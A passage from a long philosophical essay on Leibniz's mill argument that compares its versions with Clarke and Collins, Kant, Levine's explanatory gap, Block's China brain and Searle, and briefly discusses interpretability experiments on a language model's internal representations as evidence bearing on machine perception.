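When Leibniz wants to persuade, he starts from the third claim and supports it only by inviting readers to look around the mill. From there he infers that a machine cannot naturally perceive, and so that materialism is false. He may have an explanation of why the third claim is true, but looking around the mill is a quicker way to convince readers, and it does not give them that explanation.

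Duncan's distinction fits the letter to Bayle well, where the watch and the mill come first and the definition follows. It also implies that the persuasive argument is only as strong as the reader's impression of the mill. Leibniz's deeper reason cannot support that argument against an opponent who rejects the definition.

### Active perception and passive matter

In the piece on the souls of beasts, Leibniz states his reason openly.

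1. Bare matter consists only of extension and of what he calls antitypy, the property by which matter occupies space.
2. These can vary only in place, size and shape, and such variations involve no action.
3. Perception consists in some action.
4. From a thing considered by itself, we can deduce only variations of its own attributes.
5. So we cannot deduce perception from bare matter, or from any machine made of it.

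The fourth step is a version of the premise that a thing's properties must be explicable from its nature. In a letter of 1703 to the Dutch physicist Burcher de Volder, Leibniz says that modifications "only limit things and do not increase them". A carpenter can cut a round table top from a square board because the round shape only limits what was already there. But no modification could produce activity in something wholly passive, because it has no activity to limit.

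Each wheel in a running mill only passes on motion that it received from another, and the first wheel received it from the wind or the stream. Leibniz holds that motion, considered only as a change of place, contains nothing active. He says that mechanism can explain neither perception nor the principle of action and motion. On this reading, a machine cannot perceive for the same reason that it cannot start anything, so the argument is less about minds than it first appears.

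Rozemond regards this as Leibniz's own understanding of the mill argument. Lodge, who had earlier defended only the reading based on the unity of perception, now accepts that some of the passages depend on activity. The piece on souls plainly does, and so does a discussion in Book IV of the *New Essays*, where Leibniz says that active powers must come from substances and cannot come from matter "considered as wholly mechanical". Locke had told Stillingfleet that matter as such lacks activity, which would explain why Leibniz expected him to agree. Lodge suggests that the passage in the preface may rest on the same idea. It may, but Leibniz does not mention passivity there when he brings in the watch and the mill.

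The draft to Sophie Charlotte probably belongs here too, since Leibniz describes reflection on oneself as "a truly internal action". The phrase also hints at a different argument, that in a machine one part acts on another, whereas in thinking a single thing acts on itself. Rozemond finds traces of this argument elsewhere. Duncan asks what an internal action is, how we know that thinking is one, and why shapes and motions could not produce it. In 1704 Leibniz told the English philosopher Damaris Masham that we know by experience that souls act internally, which answers only the second question.

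Leibniz thought that there are monads everywhere, including in mills, so he did not believe that real bodies consist of bare matter. Hansen (2019), in *Worlds Apart*, quotes a letter of 1698 in which Leibniz says that a flint does not itself perceive but has perceiving things in it, "as worms are in cheese". A human body is as material as a mill, yet it has a soul. The passivity of matter explains why neither the body nor the mill perceives on its own account, but not why only the body has a soul. Hansen thinks the difference is that a living body has a kind of organic unity, based on action, that a mill lacks. So even if the mill argument succeeds, it does not establish which bodies have souls.

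### Which argument is in the *Monadology*?

Leibniz offers none of these reasons in section 17 itself. Anthony Savile questioned whether the section contains an argument at all. Leibniz says in its first sentence that perception cannot be explained mechanically, and the visit to the machine could be just a vivid way of repeating that claim. But he then infers that we should not look for perception in the machine, and this inference is good if a thing's properties must be explainable from its nature. The section is better read as containing an argument whose main premise he does not defend.

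Leibniz probably does not base that premise on activity. He does not call matter passive in section 17, and he mentions the "internal actions" of simple substances only after reaching his conclusion. Duncan adds that Leibniz's reasoning at that point runs in the opposite direction from his letter to Bayle. In the letter, Leibniz says that thought cannot be mechanical because it is an internal action, while in section 17 he says that the internal actions of a simple substance can consist only in perceptions and their changes.

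The choice between the unity of perception and bare inexplicability depends largely on the order of the preceding sections.

- In section 13, Leibniz argues that a simple substance must contain a multitude, because natural change is gradual, so that something changes while something else remains.
- In section 14, he says that the passing state which represents a multitude in a simple substance is what we call perception.
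- In section 16, he says that we experience this ourselves, since even the least thought we notice has some variety in its object. Anyone who thinks the soul is simple, as Bayle did, should therefore accept that a simple thing can contain a multitude.
- In section 17, he brings in the mill.

According to Duncan, Leibniz defends his definition of perception in sections 16 and 17. Section 16 might convince Bayle, but it gives Toland no reason to think that whatever perceives is simple. Section 17 has to supply that reason by ruling out the only alternative, a perceiving machine. Leibniz would be arguing in a circle if he used the definition to rule it out, so he must be relying only on the claim that perception cannot be explained mechanically.

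Lodge replies that section 14 does not introduce a definition in need of defence. Leibniz thinks he has already proved that simple substances contain a multitude, and he is now identifying this with something familiar. In section 17, Lodge argues, Leibniz asks materialists to consider their own perceiving. He expects them to notice that each of them is a single perceiver with many objects, and to realise that nothing mechanical could unify those objects in this way. Lodge insists that this is not Wilson's reading, because the unity belongs to the reader as a perceiver. She is conscious of it, but a perceiver that was not conscious would have it too.

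This answers the charge of circularity, but it requires the materialist to concede a great deal. Toland could agree that he perceives many things at once and still think that his brain does it. He would need a reason to believe that a thing with parts cannot represent many things together, and Leibniz gives none in section 17. On Duncan's reading, Toland has to admit only that parts pushing one another do not explain a perception, which is what Leibniz asks his readers to admit.

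Duncan's reading therefore fits section 17 only slightly better, because Leibniz ends the argument by contrasting the simple substance with the composite, and twelve years earlier he had given Bayle the unity of perception as a reason. If Toland had asked him why the visitor to the mill would never find an explanation, he would probably have given the same reason.

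## Whether the mill argument succeeds

According to Crane's *Leibniz and the Problem of Consciousness*, the mill argument seems to have persuaded few philosophers that materialism is false. But most objections work against only some versions of the argument. Leibniz may have based it on our mere inability to conceive of a mechanical explanation of perception, on the unity of consciousness, on the unity of perception as he defines it, or on the passivity of matter.

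### Ignorance and impossibility

The order of the chemical units along an acorn's DNA explains why it grows into an oak and not a beech, but a visitor walking around inside an enlarged acorn in 1714 would not have recognised this explanation. A visitor to the thinking machine might likewise see the explanation of a perception without recognising it. This is a serious objection to the version of the mill argument based on inexplicability alone.

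Leibniz knew the danger of relying on what we can imagine. In the reply to Bayle that Lodge quotes, he dismisses objections whose difficulty is "only one of imagination, and not of understanding".

Leibniz could answer that the visitor to the acorn did not know what its parts could do, whereas we know exactly what mechanical parts can do. They have only size, shape and motion, and they push one another. Such knowledge is sometimes enough to prove that something is impossible. For example, we know that a chess bishop that starts on a white square will never reach a black one, without trying every sequence of moves, because each diagonal move keeps it on the same colour.

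To prove his conclusion this way, Leibniz would have to identify a feature of matter that no combination of pushes can change, such as having parts or being passive, and show that perception requires the opposite. The versions based on unity and activity are attempts to do this, but the bare version cannot do it because it includes no account of what perception is.

Crane adds that the argument looks question-begging. Leibniz's opponent believes that parts pushing one another explain perception, so Leibniz can't simply report that the visitor finds such parts and no explanation. This objection is fair if the argument is meant as a proof. But the opponent doesn't explain perception just by saying that the pushing produces it, and Leibniz is entitled to ask how it does.

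### Newton's gravity

Just before he mentions the mill in the *New Essays*, Leibniz uses the same reasoning against Isaac Newton. Newton had shown that the planets move as they would if every body attracted every other with a force

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. He did not explain how the sun could pull on the earth across empty space. Duncan reconstructs Leibniz's objection roughly as follows.

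1. Nobody can conceive a mechanical explanation of how matter could attract other matter in this way.
2. If no such explanation is conceivable, matter does not have this power naturally.
3. We should not explain the workings of the physical world by miracles.
4. So matter does not have this power.

Newton's theory was enormously successful, and Duncan thinks there is a good sense in which Newton was right and Leibniz was wrong. Leibniz rejected a real feature of the world because he would accept only explanations in terms of pushing. That gives us less reason to trust his confidence, a few lines later, that perception is inexplicable.

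Leibniz could still be right about perception. As Duncan points out, allowing other physical forces may not make the mind any easier to explain. If the wheels in the mill attracted one another as well as pushing, the visitor would have more to observe but would be no closer to explaining a perception.

Physicists did not settle for a bare power of attraction either. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained gravity by the curvature of space and time, which affects a body where it is, so the sun does not have to act on it directly from a distance. Leibniz had good reason to ask for a further explanation, but he was wrong about what kind it had to be.

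Lodge suggests that Leibniz objected to gravity because Newton's followers attributed an active power to passive matter. If so, Leibniz's mistake about gravity counts mainly against the version of the mill argument that depends on matter being passive.

### A visitor inside the calculator

Imagine Leibniz's calculating machine enlarged to the size of a mill, with someone using it to add 38 to 47. The units wheel turns eight places, from 7 to 5, and as it passes from 9 to 0 a lever pushes the tens wheel on by one. The tens wheel also turns three places for the 3 in 38, so it moves from 4 to 8, and the windows show 85.

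The wheels completely explain the addition, even though the visitor has seen nothing among the teeth, levers and wheels that looks like addition. Each wheel has ten positions, so a wheel that starts at a and turns b places stops at the last digit of a + b, and it triggers a carry whenever a + b reaches 10. Anyone who knows this, and knows that the positions stand for digits, can see why the machine gets its sums right. So the visitor needed a different description of the same wheels rather than another part.

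Crane reports a similar example from John Searle. Someone small enough to walk around a water molecule would see nothing that explains why water is wet, but its molecular structure may still explain it. Leibniz could accept both examples, though he would say that perception is a different case. He was proud that a brass machine could imitate an operation of reason, and he thought mechanism explained how liquids behave.

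Whether perceiving differs from adding in this way depends on what perceiving involves. A machine can add if it shows the right total for any two numbers, and once the visitor sees why the wheels do this, nothing about the addition remains unexplained. If perceiving is keeping an internal record of one's surroundings and using it to act, a visitor could in principle trace that through the machine too. But if perceiving includes feeling something, a visitor who had traced every step could still wonder whether the machine felt anything.

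Leibniz could also point out that the wheel positions stand for digits only because people read them that way. If a machine's inner states represented things only to someone who read them, we would still have to explain the reader's perceptions. A materialist therefore has to show how a state can represent something for the machine itself. A state that tracks an obstacle and steers the machine around it is a partial answer, because it guides the machine whether or not anyone reads it.

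### Clarke and Collins on wholes and parts

The versions based on unity assume that many parts cannot together have one perception. The English philosophers Samuel Clarke (1675–1729) and Anthony Collins (1676–1729) debated almost the same assumption between 1706 and 1708. Clarke, an ally of Newton, was answering Henry Dodwell, a biblical scholar who held that the soul naturally dies with the body. Collins, a freethinker and friend of Locke, replied that Clarke's argument was inconclusive. Their exchange grew to over 400 pages (Attfield 1977, *Clarke, Collins and Compounds*).

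Clarke asks us to imagine three hundred particles, each a mile from the next. They obviously do not make up one conscious being. He then brings them together until they touch, and asks how this could make them one, since they are still as distinct as before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anthony Collins* (2003) sets out his argument in detail.

1. Any piece of matter consists of distinct parts.
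2. A real quality of a whole is made up of qualities of the same kind in its parts, as the height of a wall is made up of the heights of its bricks and mortar.
3. So if a brain were conscious, its parts would be conscious too.
4. But one mind is not a crowd of smaller minds.
5. So a brain is not conscious.

Collins attacked the second step by arguing that the particles of a rose together have the power to produce a sweet smell in us, though none smells sweet singly. Clarke answered that the smell is in the person, not the rose. Collins's example of the eye is better. Matter still has size however finely we divide it, but altering even a small part of an eye may entirely destroy its power to contribute to sight, because that power depends on how the parts fit together. Clarke replied that this power was not a real quality, which is hard to believe of a working eye.

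Clarke also objected that the brain's particles keep changing, so it could not preserve anyone's memories. Collins supposed that a man of forty remembers being carried to a fair when he was five, although none of the matter he had then remains. On Collins's account, the man has recalled the fair from time to time and each time imprinted the memory on newer particles, so an organisation can persist even after all its matter has been replaced.

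Collins called Clarke's case an argument from ignorance. He thought that particles with different powers might jointly cause a power that none had alone, so the new power would not come from nothing. But he conceded that a whole and its parts must have qualities of the same general kind. For example, the parts of a round body need not be round, but they must have some shape. He suggested that consciousness might be a kind of motion made up of other motions, as a round shape is made up of other shapes.

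Clarke's strong reply was that we can show by geometry how arcs make a circle, but nobody could show how motions make a thought. Collins had a good answer of a different sort. Clarke believed souls were extended, but if they were, God could divide them, and by Clarke's own reasoning they could not be conscious. This objection does not affect Leibniz, whose simple substances have no extension.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that eighteenth-century dualists thought Clarke had won and materialists thought Collins had. Collins was right about at least the second step. Attfield finds that this step works for the weight of a horse and cart but not for the horse's power to run, since a horse's nerves and muscles do not themselves run. Uzgalis writes that later discoveries in chemistry and biology underline the importance of properties that depend on organisation.

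Leibniz could grant all this and still ask for an explanation. Someone who knows how muscles pull on bones can work out that the horse will run, because running is a motion of the whole that results from motions of its parts. But if consciousness emerged from the brain in a way that no knowledge of the brain could explain, it would be the sort of unintelligible quality that Leibniz rejected. Collins showed only that we cannot rule out consciousness resulting from organisation merely because no single particle is conscious.

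Attfield's own view differs from both men's. He attributes consciousness to the whole living animal, not to its brain or to an immaterial soul, and he does not think that the arrangement of the animal's parts logically entails consciousness.

### Kant on the unity of a thought

Immanuel Kant examined the inference from a unified thought to a simple soul in his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), and called it the Second Paralogism. A paralogism is an argument with a hidden fallacy. If twelve people each think of one word of a twelve-word verse, nobody thinks the whole verse, so it seems that a whole thought must belong to a single thing without parts.

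Kant replied that many things could produce one thought together without contradiction, just as the motion of a body is the combined motion of all its parts. The example of the verse supports this reply. The twelve people have not told one another their words, so the example shows only that unconnected parts do not add up to a thinker, and leaves open whether connected parts could.

Kant also explained why it is tempting to infer that the thinker has no parts. I can attach "I think" to any of my thoughts, and this "I" seems to have no parts because it contains no information about what I am. The thinker could still have parts, just as a letter that begins "I regret to inform you" may be the work of a committee.

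This objection most damages the version of the argument based on the unity of consciousness. It also weakens Lodge's reading of section 17 of the *Monadology*, which relies on readers' awareness of themselves as single perceivers. Lodge answers that Leibniz and his contemporaries would not have worried about Kant's distinction. That supports his reading as an account of what Leibniz meant, but it does not show that the inference is sound.

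A follower of Leibniz could reply that we easily understand how the motions of a body's parts combine, but nobody understands how parts could combine to think. Kant would agree that we don't understand this. He denied only that we can infer from the unity of our thoughts what kind of thing thinks them, and he was not defending materialism.

### Whether matter is passive

The version based on activity assumes that matter is passive, which some of Leibniz's contemporaries denied. In 1704 Toland argued that motion is essential to matter. Clarke thought matter was inert and attributed gravity to God's continual action, but Collins was inclined to think gravity was a natural power that God gave to matter at the beginning.

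Physicists now describe matter very differently than Leibniz's opponents did. An electron has mass and electric charge but no known size or shape, and it repels other electrons without touching them. A uranium nucleus can last a billion years and then break up without being struck. Matter of this kind is not passive in the sense the argument requires.

The mill argument may still be good against anyone who thinks that real bodies consist of purely passive matter, but materialists today do not think this, and Leibniz did not either.

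Leibniz could also reply that physics has not shown matter to be fully active in his sense. He called a thing active if it produces its successive states from within, and an electron mostly responds to its surroundings according to fixed laws. The uranium nucleus comes closer to being active, but its breaking up gives us no reason to think that it perceives, because an activity need not be a perception. Modern physics removes Leibniz's reason for saying that matter cannot perceive, but it does not explain how matter could.

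### Looking inside language models

*Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) applies the mill to AI in deliberately schematic form. In this version, a mechanism might produce suitable reports and actions, but that would not by itself establish that it had a compact, reusable internal organisation. Researchers can now look for such organisation directly.

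Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of activity patterns inside the company's model Claude, each linked to a word the model is in a position to use. When researchers asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" likewise changed the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency.

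Leibniz's visitor only observes the mill's parts, but these researchers also changed the machine's internal states, so they could tell which ones made a difference. Leibniz compares a brain to a mirror. A mirror doesn't use its image, but the researchers found that many processes in a machine made of parts use the same representation. This shared use is a kind of unity, though not the kind Leibniz wanted, because each representation is spread over many units.

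Such findings need interpretation, just as a visitor to the calculator must know that wheel positions stand for digits. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that such research makes it increasingly hard to regard the models as mere imitators, but only when combined with a theory of what understanding is.

The experiments do not show that Claude feels anything, and Anthropic doubts that any experiment could settle the question. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache expect the puzzle about experience to disappear once we know enough about how conscious information is processed. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and three colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that research on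 language models' mechanisms has produced so far, but they remain very uncertain whether the models have experiences.

### The versions judged separately

The version based on activity fails against modern materialism because its premise about matter is false. The version based on the unity of consciousness also fails, unless someone can show that connected parts could never have one experience. Leibniz does not prove this, and Collins and Kant gave good reasons to doubt it.

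If perception can occur only in something without parts, as Leibniz's definition says, then no machine perceives. The version of the argument based on the unity of perception is therefore valid, but it needs a separate proof that people perceive in this sense. A materialist can accept that machines lack "perceptions" under this definition and say that people lack them too. To answer this, Leibniz would need his general argument for simple substances, which the mill does nothing to strengthen.

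The bare version of the mill argument does not prove that machines cannot perceive, since we may have missed the explanation. But it is the hardest version to dismiss, because it needs no special definition of perception and no theory of matter. Research on brains and machines has begun to answer it if perceiving means representing things and using the representations, but if perceiving includes feeling, the visitor to the mill can still fairly say that nobody has pointed out the explanation.

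## From the mill to the explanatory gap and the China brain

Philosophers now call this missing explanation the "explanatory gap". Joseph Levine introduced the idea in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983) without mentioning Leibniz, but several philosophers have read the mill as an early version of his argument. Five years earlier, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block had imagined a mechanism far larger than a mill, a nation whose citizens together do the work of one brain.

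### Pain and the firing of C-fibres

Levine starts from an argument by the American philosopher Saul Kripke about two statements:

- Heat is the motion of molecules.
- Pain is the firing of C-fibres (a kind of nerve fibre that carries pain signals).

Kripke held that if a statement such as "heat is the motion of molecules" or "pain is the firing of C-fibres" is true, it could not have been false. Yet we seem able to imagine heat without moving molecules, and pain without C-fibres. Kripke argued that in the case of heat, we are really imagining something else that feels warm and makes mercury expand. He could not say the same about pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He concluded that the statement about C-fibres is false.

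Levine keeps the contrast between heat and pain but draws a weaker conclusion. Before anyone knew what heat was, people thought of it as whatever warms us, expands mercury and makes some gases rise. Physics and chemistry show how moving molecules do all this, which leaves nothing more about heat to explain. C-fibres explain a good deal about pain too. When sharp metal pierces the skin, it excites nerve endings, which excite the C-fibres, and the person pulls away. But pain also feels a certain way, and nothing we know about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel like that. Colour raises the same difficulty. The physical explanation of seeing a ripe apple differs from that of seeing a cucumber, but we can just as easily imagine each explanation going with the other colour experience.

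Levine thinks that, if materialism is true, it would be odd for the link between physical states and feelings to be a brute fact. Physicists do not derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, and he is content to accept it as a brute fact. He thinks feelings are different because only highly organised physical systems have them, and that level of organisation is far above the basic laws of physics.

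Levine does not conclude that materialism is false. In a later essay, *On Leaving Out What It's Like*, he writes that what we can imagine "is an epistemological matter", meaning that it concerns our knowledge. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres even if we never see why. But he thinks materialists then face a further problem. Suppose we meet aliens who behave as if they were in pain but whose nervous systems work by hydraulics, with "D-valves" that open where our C-fibres fire. Pain might be the firing of C-fibres alone, or it might also be the opening of D-valves. If we knew why C-fibres hurt, we could check whether D-valves had the relevant property. Without that explanation, Levine thinks, no evidence could decide the matter.

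David Papineau (2011) thinks the impression of a gap comes entirely from an intuitive conviction that dualism is true. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, they are one thing and there is no connection to explain, just as nobody needs to explain why Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens. This is a good reply to the question of why the firing and the feeling go together. It helps less with the aliens, because someone who accepts that pain is a physical state still has to find out which one.

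### Comparing the gap with the mill

The mill argument comes closest to the explanatory gap on Duncan's reading, where the argument relies only on our inability to conceive of a mechanical explanation.

| | The mill | The explanatory gap |
|---|---|---|
| What needs explaining | Perception, conscious or not | How an experience feels |
| What may explain it | The sizes, shapes and motions of parts | Any physical or functional property |
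| What goes wrong | We cannot conceive how these could combine to produce perception | Nothing about the physical state makes the feeling intelligible |
| The link to reality | Whatever belongs to a thing naturally is explicable from its nature | If materialism is true, physical mechanisms make everything at higher levels intelligible |
| Conclusion | Machines do not naturally perceive | We lack an explanation, though materialism may be true |

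Leibniz and Levine differ most in what they think needs explaining. If a sleeper's mind registers a cart in the street without her noticing, Leibniz counts this as a perception and thinks no mechanism could explain it. It poses no problem for Levine, because it does not feel like anything. Levine also lets the materialist appeal to any physical force, while Leibniz accepted only explanations in which bodies push one another and so was troubled by Newton's gravity.

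Levine and Leibniz agree more about the link between explanation and reality than their conclusions suggest. Levine says materialism implies that physical mechanisms make every higher-level phenomenon intelligible. If the feeling of pain is unintelligible in physical terms, then materialism seems to be false, which is how Leibniz argues. Levine can avoid this conclusion only if he means that the feeling is unintelligible to us, and that there may be a connection we cannot see. Leibniz thought he could rule out that possibility, but he had no reliable way to distinguish what we do not understand from what nobody could understand.

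They also disagree about whether feelings fit the bodily states that accompany them. Levine credits Locke with seeing the problem. Locke thought that the motions of particles have no intelligible connection with the sensations they produce, and that the two go together because God chose to attach them. As Duncan notes, Leibniz attacked this opinion in the *New Essays*, arguing that God would not create such arbitrary connections. Leibniz admitted that a pain is nothing like the movement of a pin, but he thought it might closely resemble the motions that the pin causes in the body. So he believed there was a reason why an injury feels painful rather than some other way, provided that something is there to perceive it. But he thought no mechanism could explain how anything in a machine could perceive at all.

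### A nation in place of a brain

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of its causes, its effects on behaviour and its relations to other mental states. Pain, for example, might be whatever state results from injury and makes people worry and cry out. On this view, a creature without C-fibres could be in pain, because it does not matter what the state consists of.

Block explains the idea with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If someone inserts a nickel (five cents) when the machine is in its first state, it gives out nothing and goes into its second state. Another nickel then produces a Coke and returns it to the first state. A dime (ten cents) in the second state produces a Coke and a nickel in change. A table of such rules fully describes the two states, and levers or circuits could implement it equally well. On the simplest version of functionalism,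 a person's desires are states of this sort in a much longer table, though no functionalist thinks the machine wants a nickel when it is in its second state.

Block then supposes that the government of China agrees to spend an hour carrying out the table that describes you. Each of the country's people, about a billion at the time, gets a two-way radio, and an artificial body elsewhere sends and receives signals.

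1. Something touches the body, and its nerves send a signal by radio.
2. Satellites that everyone in China can see display a letter, which shows the state the system is in.
3. One citizen has the task of responding to that signal when that letter is showing. She sends the prescribed signal to the nerves that move the body, and changes the letter.
4. The citizens wait for the next signal.

If someone pinches the body, it winces and complains as you would. According to functionalism, the whole system is then in pain, though every citizen may feel fine. Block thinks there is serious doubt whether the system feels anything. If it feels nothing, being in pain cannot be the same as being in the state the table describes.

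Block had made the same point on a smaller scale. He says it would be easy to build a machine with artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a tape recording of "ouch", connected to satisfy a very simple theory of pain. This machine is much like Descartes's, which cries out when touched. Descartes argued that his machine had no mind because its replies were so limited. The nation's behaviour is as rich as yours, so Block has to rely on our judgement of what is inside.

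### Speed, size and unfamiliar parts

That judgement might be wrong. One objection is that people with radios would work so slowly that nobody could talk to the system or play cards with it. Block replies that we might discover intelligent creatures so slow that they seemed almost lifeless until we watched them in time-lapse films. They might tell us in turn that they had to slow down films of us. It would be strange to deny that they had feelings just because they were slow.

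The number of people involved is a more serious difficulty. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's calculation that representing a mind adequately would take at least 10^30,000,000 people. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a crowd of that size. The number is so large because Block needs a separate person for every combination of signal and state, much as the builder of a talking machine gives it a separate reply for every remark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a version that avoids this, in which the citizens telephone one another in the pattern in which neurons set one another off. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so each of a billion citizens would stand in for only about 86. But this version also copies the brain much more closely, and a functionalist could reasonably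 say that this makes the nation's pain easier to believe in.

Perhaps the nation seems mindless only because we are not used to minds made of people. Block concedes that a lump of grey tissue seems no more likely to have feelings than a group of little men. He answers that we know brains can have feelings because we have both, but we don't know this about nations. He adds that people designed the system to imitate you, which is enough to explain its winces. These are good reasons to think its behaviour is weak evidence of pain, but they do not show that it feels none. Block also admits that strong intuitions can be false, as when people were sure that the earth stood still. His case therefore depends on his claim that nobody has a good independent argument for functionalism.

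Another suggestion is that the nation cannot have a mind because its parts already have minds. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam had proposed such a rule so that a swarm of bees would not count as one creature in pain. Block rejects the rule with a story about tiny aliens who fly spaceships the size of electrons and protons. They fly so precisely that masses of their ships behave exactly like oxygen and carbon. You settle among them without knowing this, breathe the air and eat the plants, and within a few years your body consists mainly of spaceships. He thinks you would feel pain as before, because your nerves would still work the same way. The nation lacks this similarity to us, and he suspects this is a large part of why we doubt that it has feelings.

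David Cole gave a reason to distrust the doubt. In his thought experiment, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of his neurons is conscious and knows what it is doing. The neurons would find it hard to believe that they produced a person who understood English by squirting chemicals at one another. They would be wrong, and a citizen of China who doubts that the nation feels pain might be making the same mistake.

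### Enlarging a machine and replacing its parts

Leibniz's visitor and Block's citizens are both inside a mechanism, but the two thought experiments change different things. Leibniz changes only the machine's size, while Block keeps the pattern of causes and effects and has the citizens produce it instead. Block asks whether that pattern is enough for feeling, no matter what produces it.

A materialist could therefore agree with Block but not with Leibniz. Someone who thinks that pain depends on the chemistry of nerve cells can say that the nation feels nothing, and that an enlarged brain with the same chemistry would still feel pain. Leibniz would count that brain as another mill. He also supposes that his machine perceives and asks what could explain this, whereas Block doubts whether his nation feels anything.

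Levine uses the China brain to extend his own argument. If we can imagine a system that does everything the functionalist requires and feels no pain, then a functional description leaves the feeling as unexplained as the firing of C-fibres does. Levine needs only that we can imagine such a system, so the gap would remain even if the China brain were in fact in pain.

### Searle's water and Chalmers's hard problem

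In his book *Intentionality*, also published in 1983, the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025) used the wetness of water to object to Leibniz's argument. He thought Leibniz had looked at the wrong level. *Leibniz's Mill* (Feser, 2011) quotes a passage in which Searle says that liquidity can't be found in a single molecule, nor thirst in a single neuron.

Feser answers with a point from the philosopher Charles Landesman. If liquidity is a way molecules move around one another, a visitor who watches enough of them, rather than just one, will see it, but a visitor who watches all the neurons in a brain will still not see the thirst. "Liquidity" can also mean how water looks and feels, but then it belongs to our experience, not the water. So the comparison doesn't show that consciousness is the same kind of property as liquidity. Searle insisted elsewhere that the two differ because only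 the owner of a conscious experience has direct access to it.

Searle's reply can also be turned against his own best-known argument. In 1980 he had imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, though he understands none. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. An online comment, *My favorite response to the Chinese Room argument*, takes Searle's passage about water and replaces the mental states in it with "understanding of Chinese". The passage then becomes an objection to him, that the man in the room may be the wrong level at which to look for understanding. Searle's answer to this objection was that he could memorise the instructions, do everything in his head, and still not understand Chinese. He also believed that brains produce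 understanding through their biology, so he could consistently reject Leibniz's mill argument while keeping the Chinese Room.

In the mid-1990s the Australian philosopher David Chalmers gave the question about feeling its most familiar name, the hard problem of consciousness. To explain how a brain tells red from green, scientists need to find the mechanism that does it. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of this activity. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers goes further than Levine and concludes, as Leibniz did, that materialism is false. Yet he thinks that, by a law of nature, anything with the same detailed organisation as a brain would have the same experiences, even if it were made of people. So someone can accept the explanatory gap without sharing Block's doubts about the nation.

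### Whether Leibniz anticipated these arguments

Crane names Searle and Paul Churchland among the philosophers who find an explanatory gap in the mill, and gives two reasons for disagreeing with them. First, Leibniz's subject is perception, which is closer to what we would now call mental representation than to consciousness. Second, Leibniz is attacking the idea that a composite thing could perceive. The word "materialism" does not appear in the *Monadology*, although Leibniz was willing to name his opponents elsewhere.

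The point about materialism holds at most for the *Monadology* (1714), because Leibniz had already used the mill to argue against materialism. In 1702 he used it against Toland, who thought that matter could think, and soon afterwards, in his reply to Locke, he used it to argue that matter does not think naturally.

The point about perception is much stronger. Lodge likewise finds it implausible that Leibniz was concerned with how experiences feel. Leibniz does apply the argument to perception "and what depends upon it", which includes conscious sensation, and a defender of the usual view could cite this. But he thinks sensation is inexplicable because it is a kind of perception, not because of how it feels. Lodge told Richard Marshall in an interview that the version based on the passivity of matter might interest Searle and Rorty less, because it depends on a seventeenth-century conception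 of matter.

Some of the disagreement is about what "explanatory gap" means. When Blank speaks of one in the mill, he means that separate parts cannot explain the unity of a mind. Leibniz certainly described a gap in this loose sense, but not Levine's, which concerns feeling and is compatible with materialism.

There is also little evidence that the mill influenced Levine or Block. Levine acknowledges Kripke, Locke and Thomas Nagel's essay on what it is like to be a bat. Similar stories can arise independently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich published one in 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence. Block seems not to have drawn on it for his China brain. The mill is a good precedent for Levine's method of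 granting the physical facts and asking what they explain, and a more distant one for Block's.

Crane adds that if the problem of consciousness is how experience can exist in a fundamentally material world, Leibniz could not have had it, because he thought the world consists of things that perceive. His own problem was to explain why some perceptions are conscious when most are not. His remarks about a wild boar that notices someone shouting at it suggest that he never entirely settled the question.
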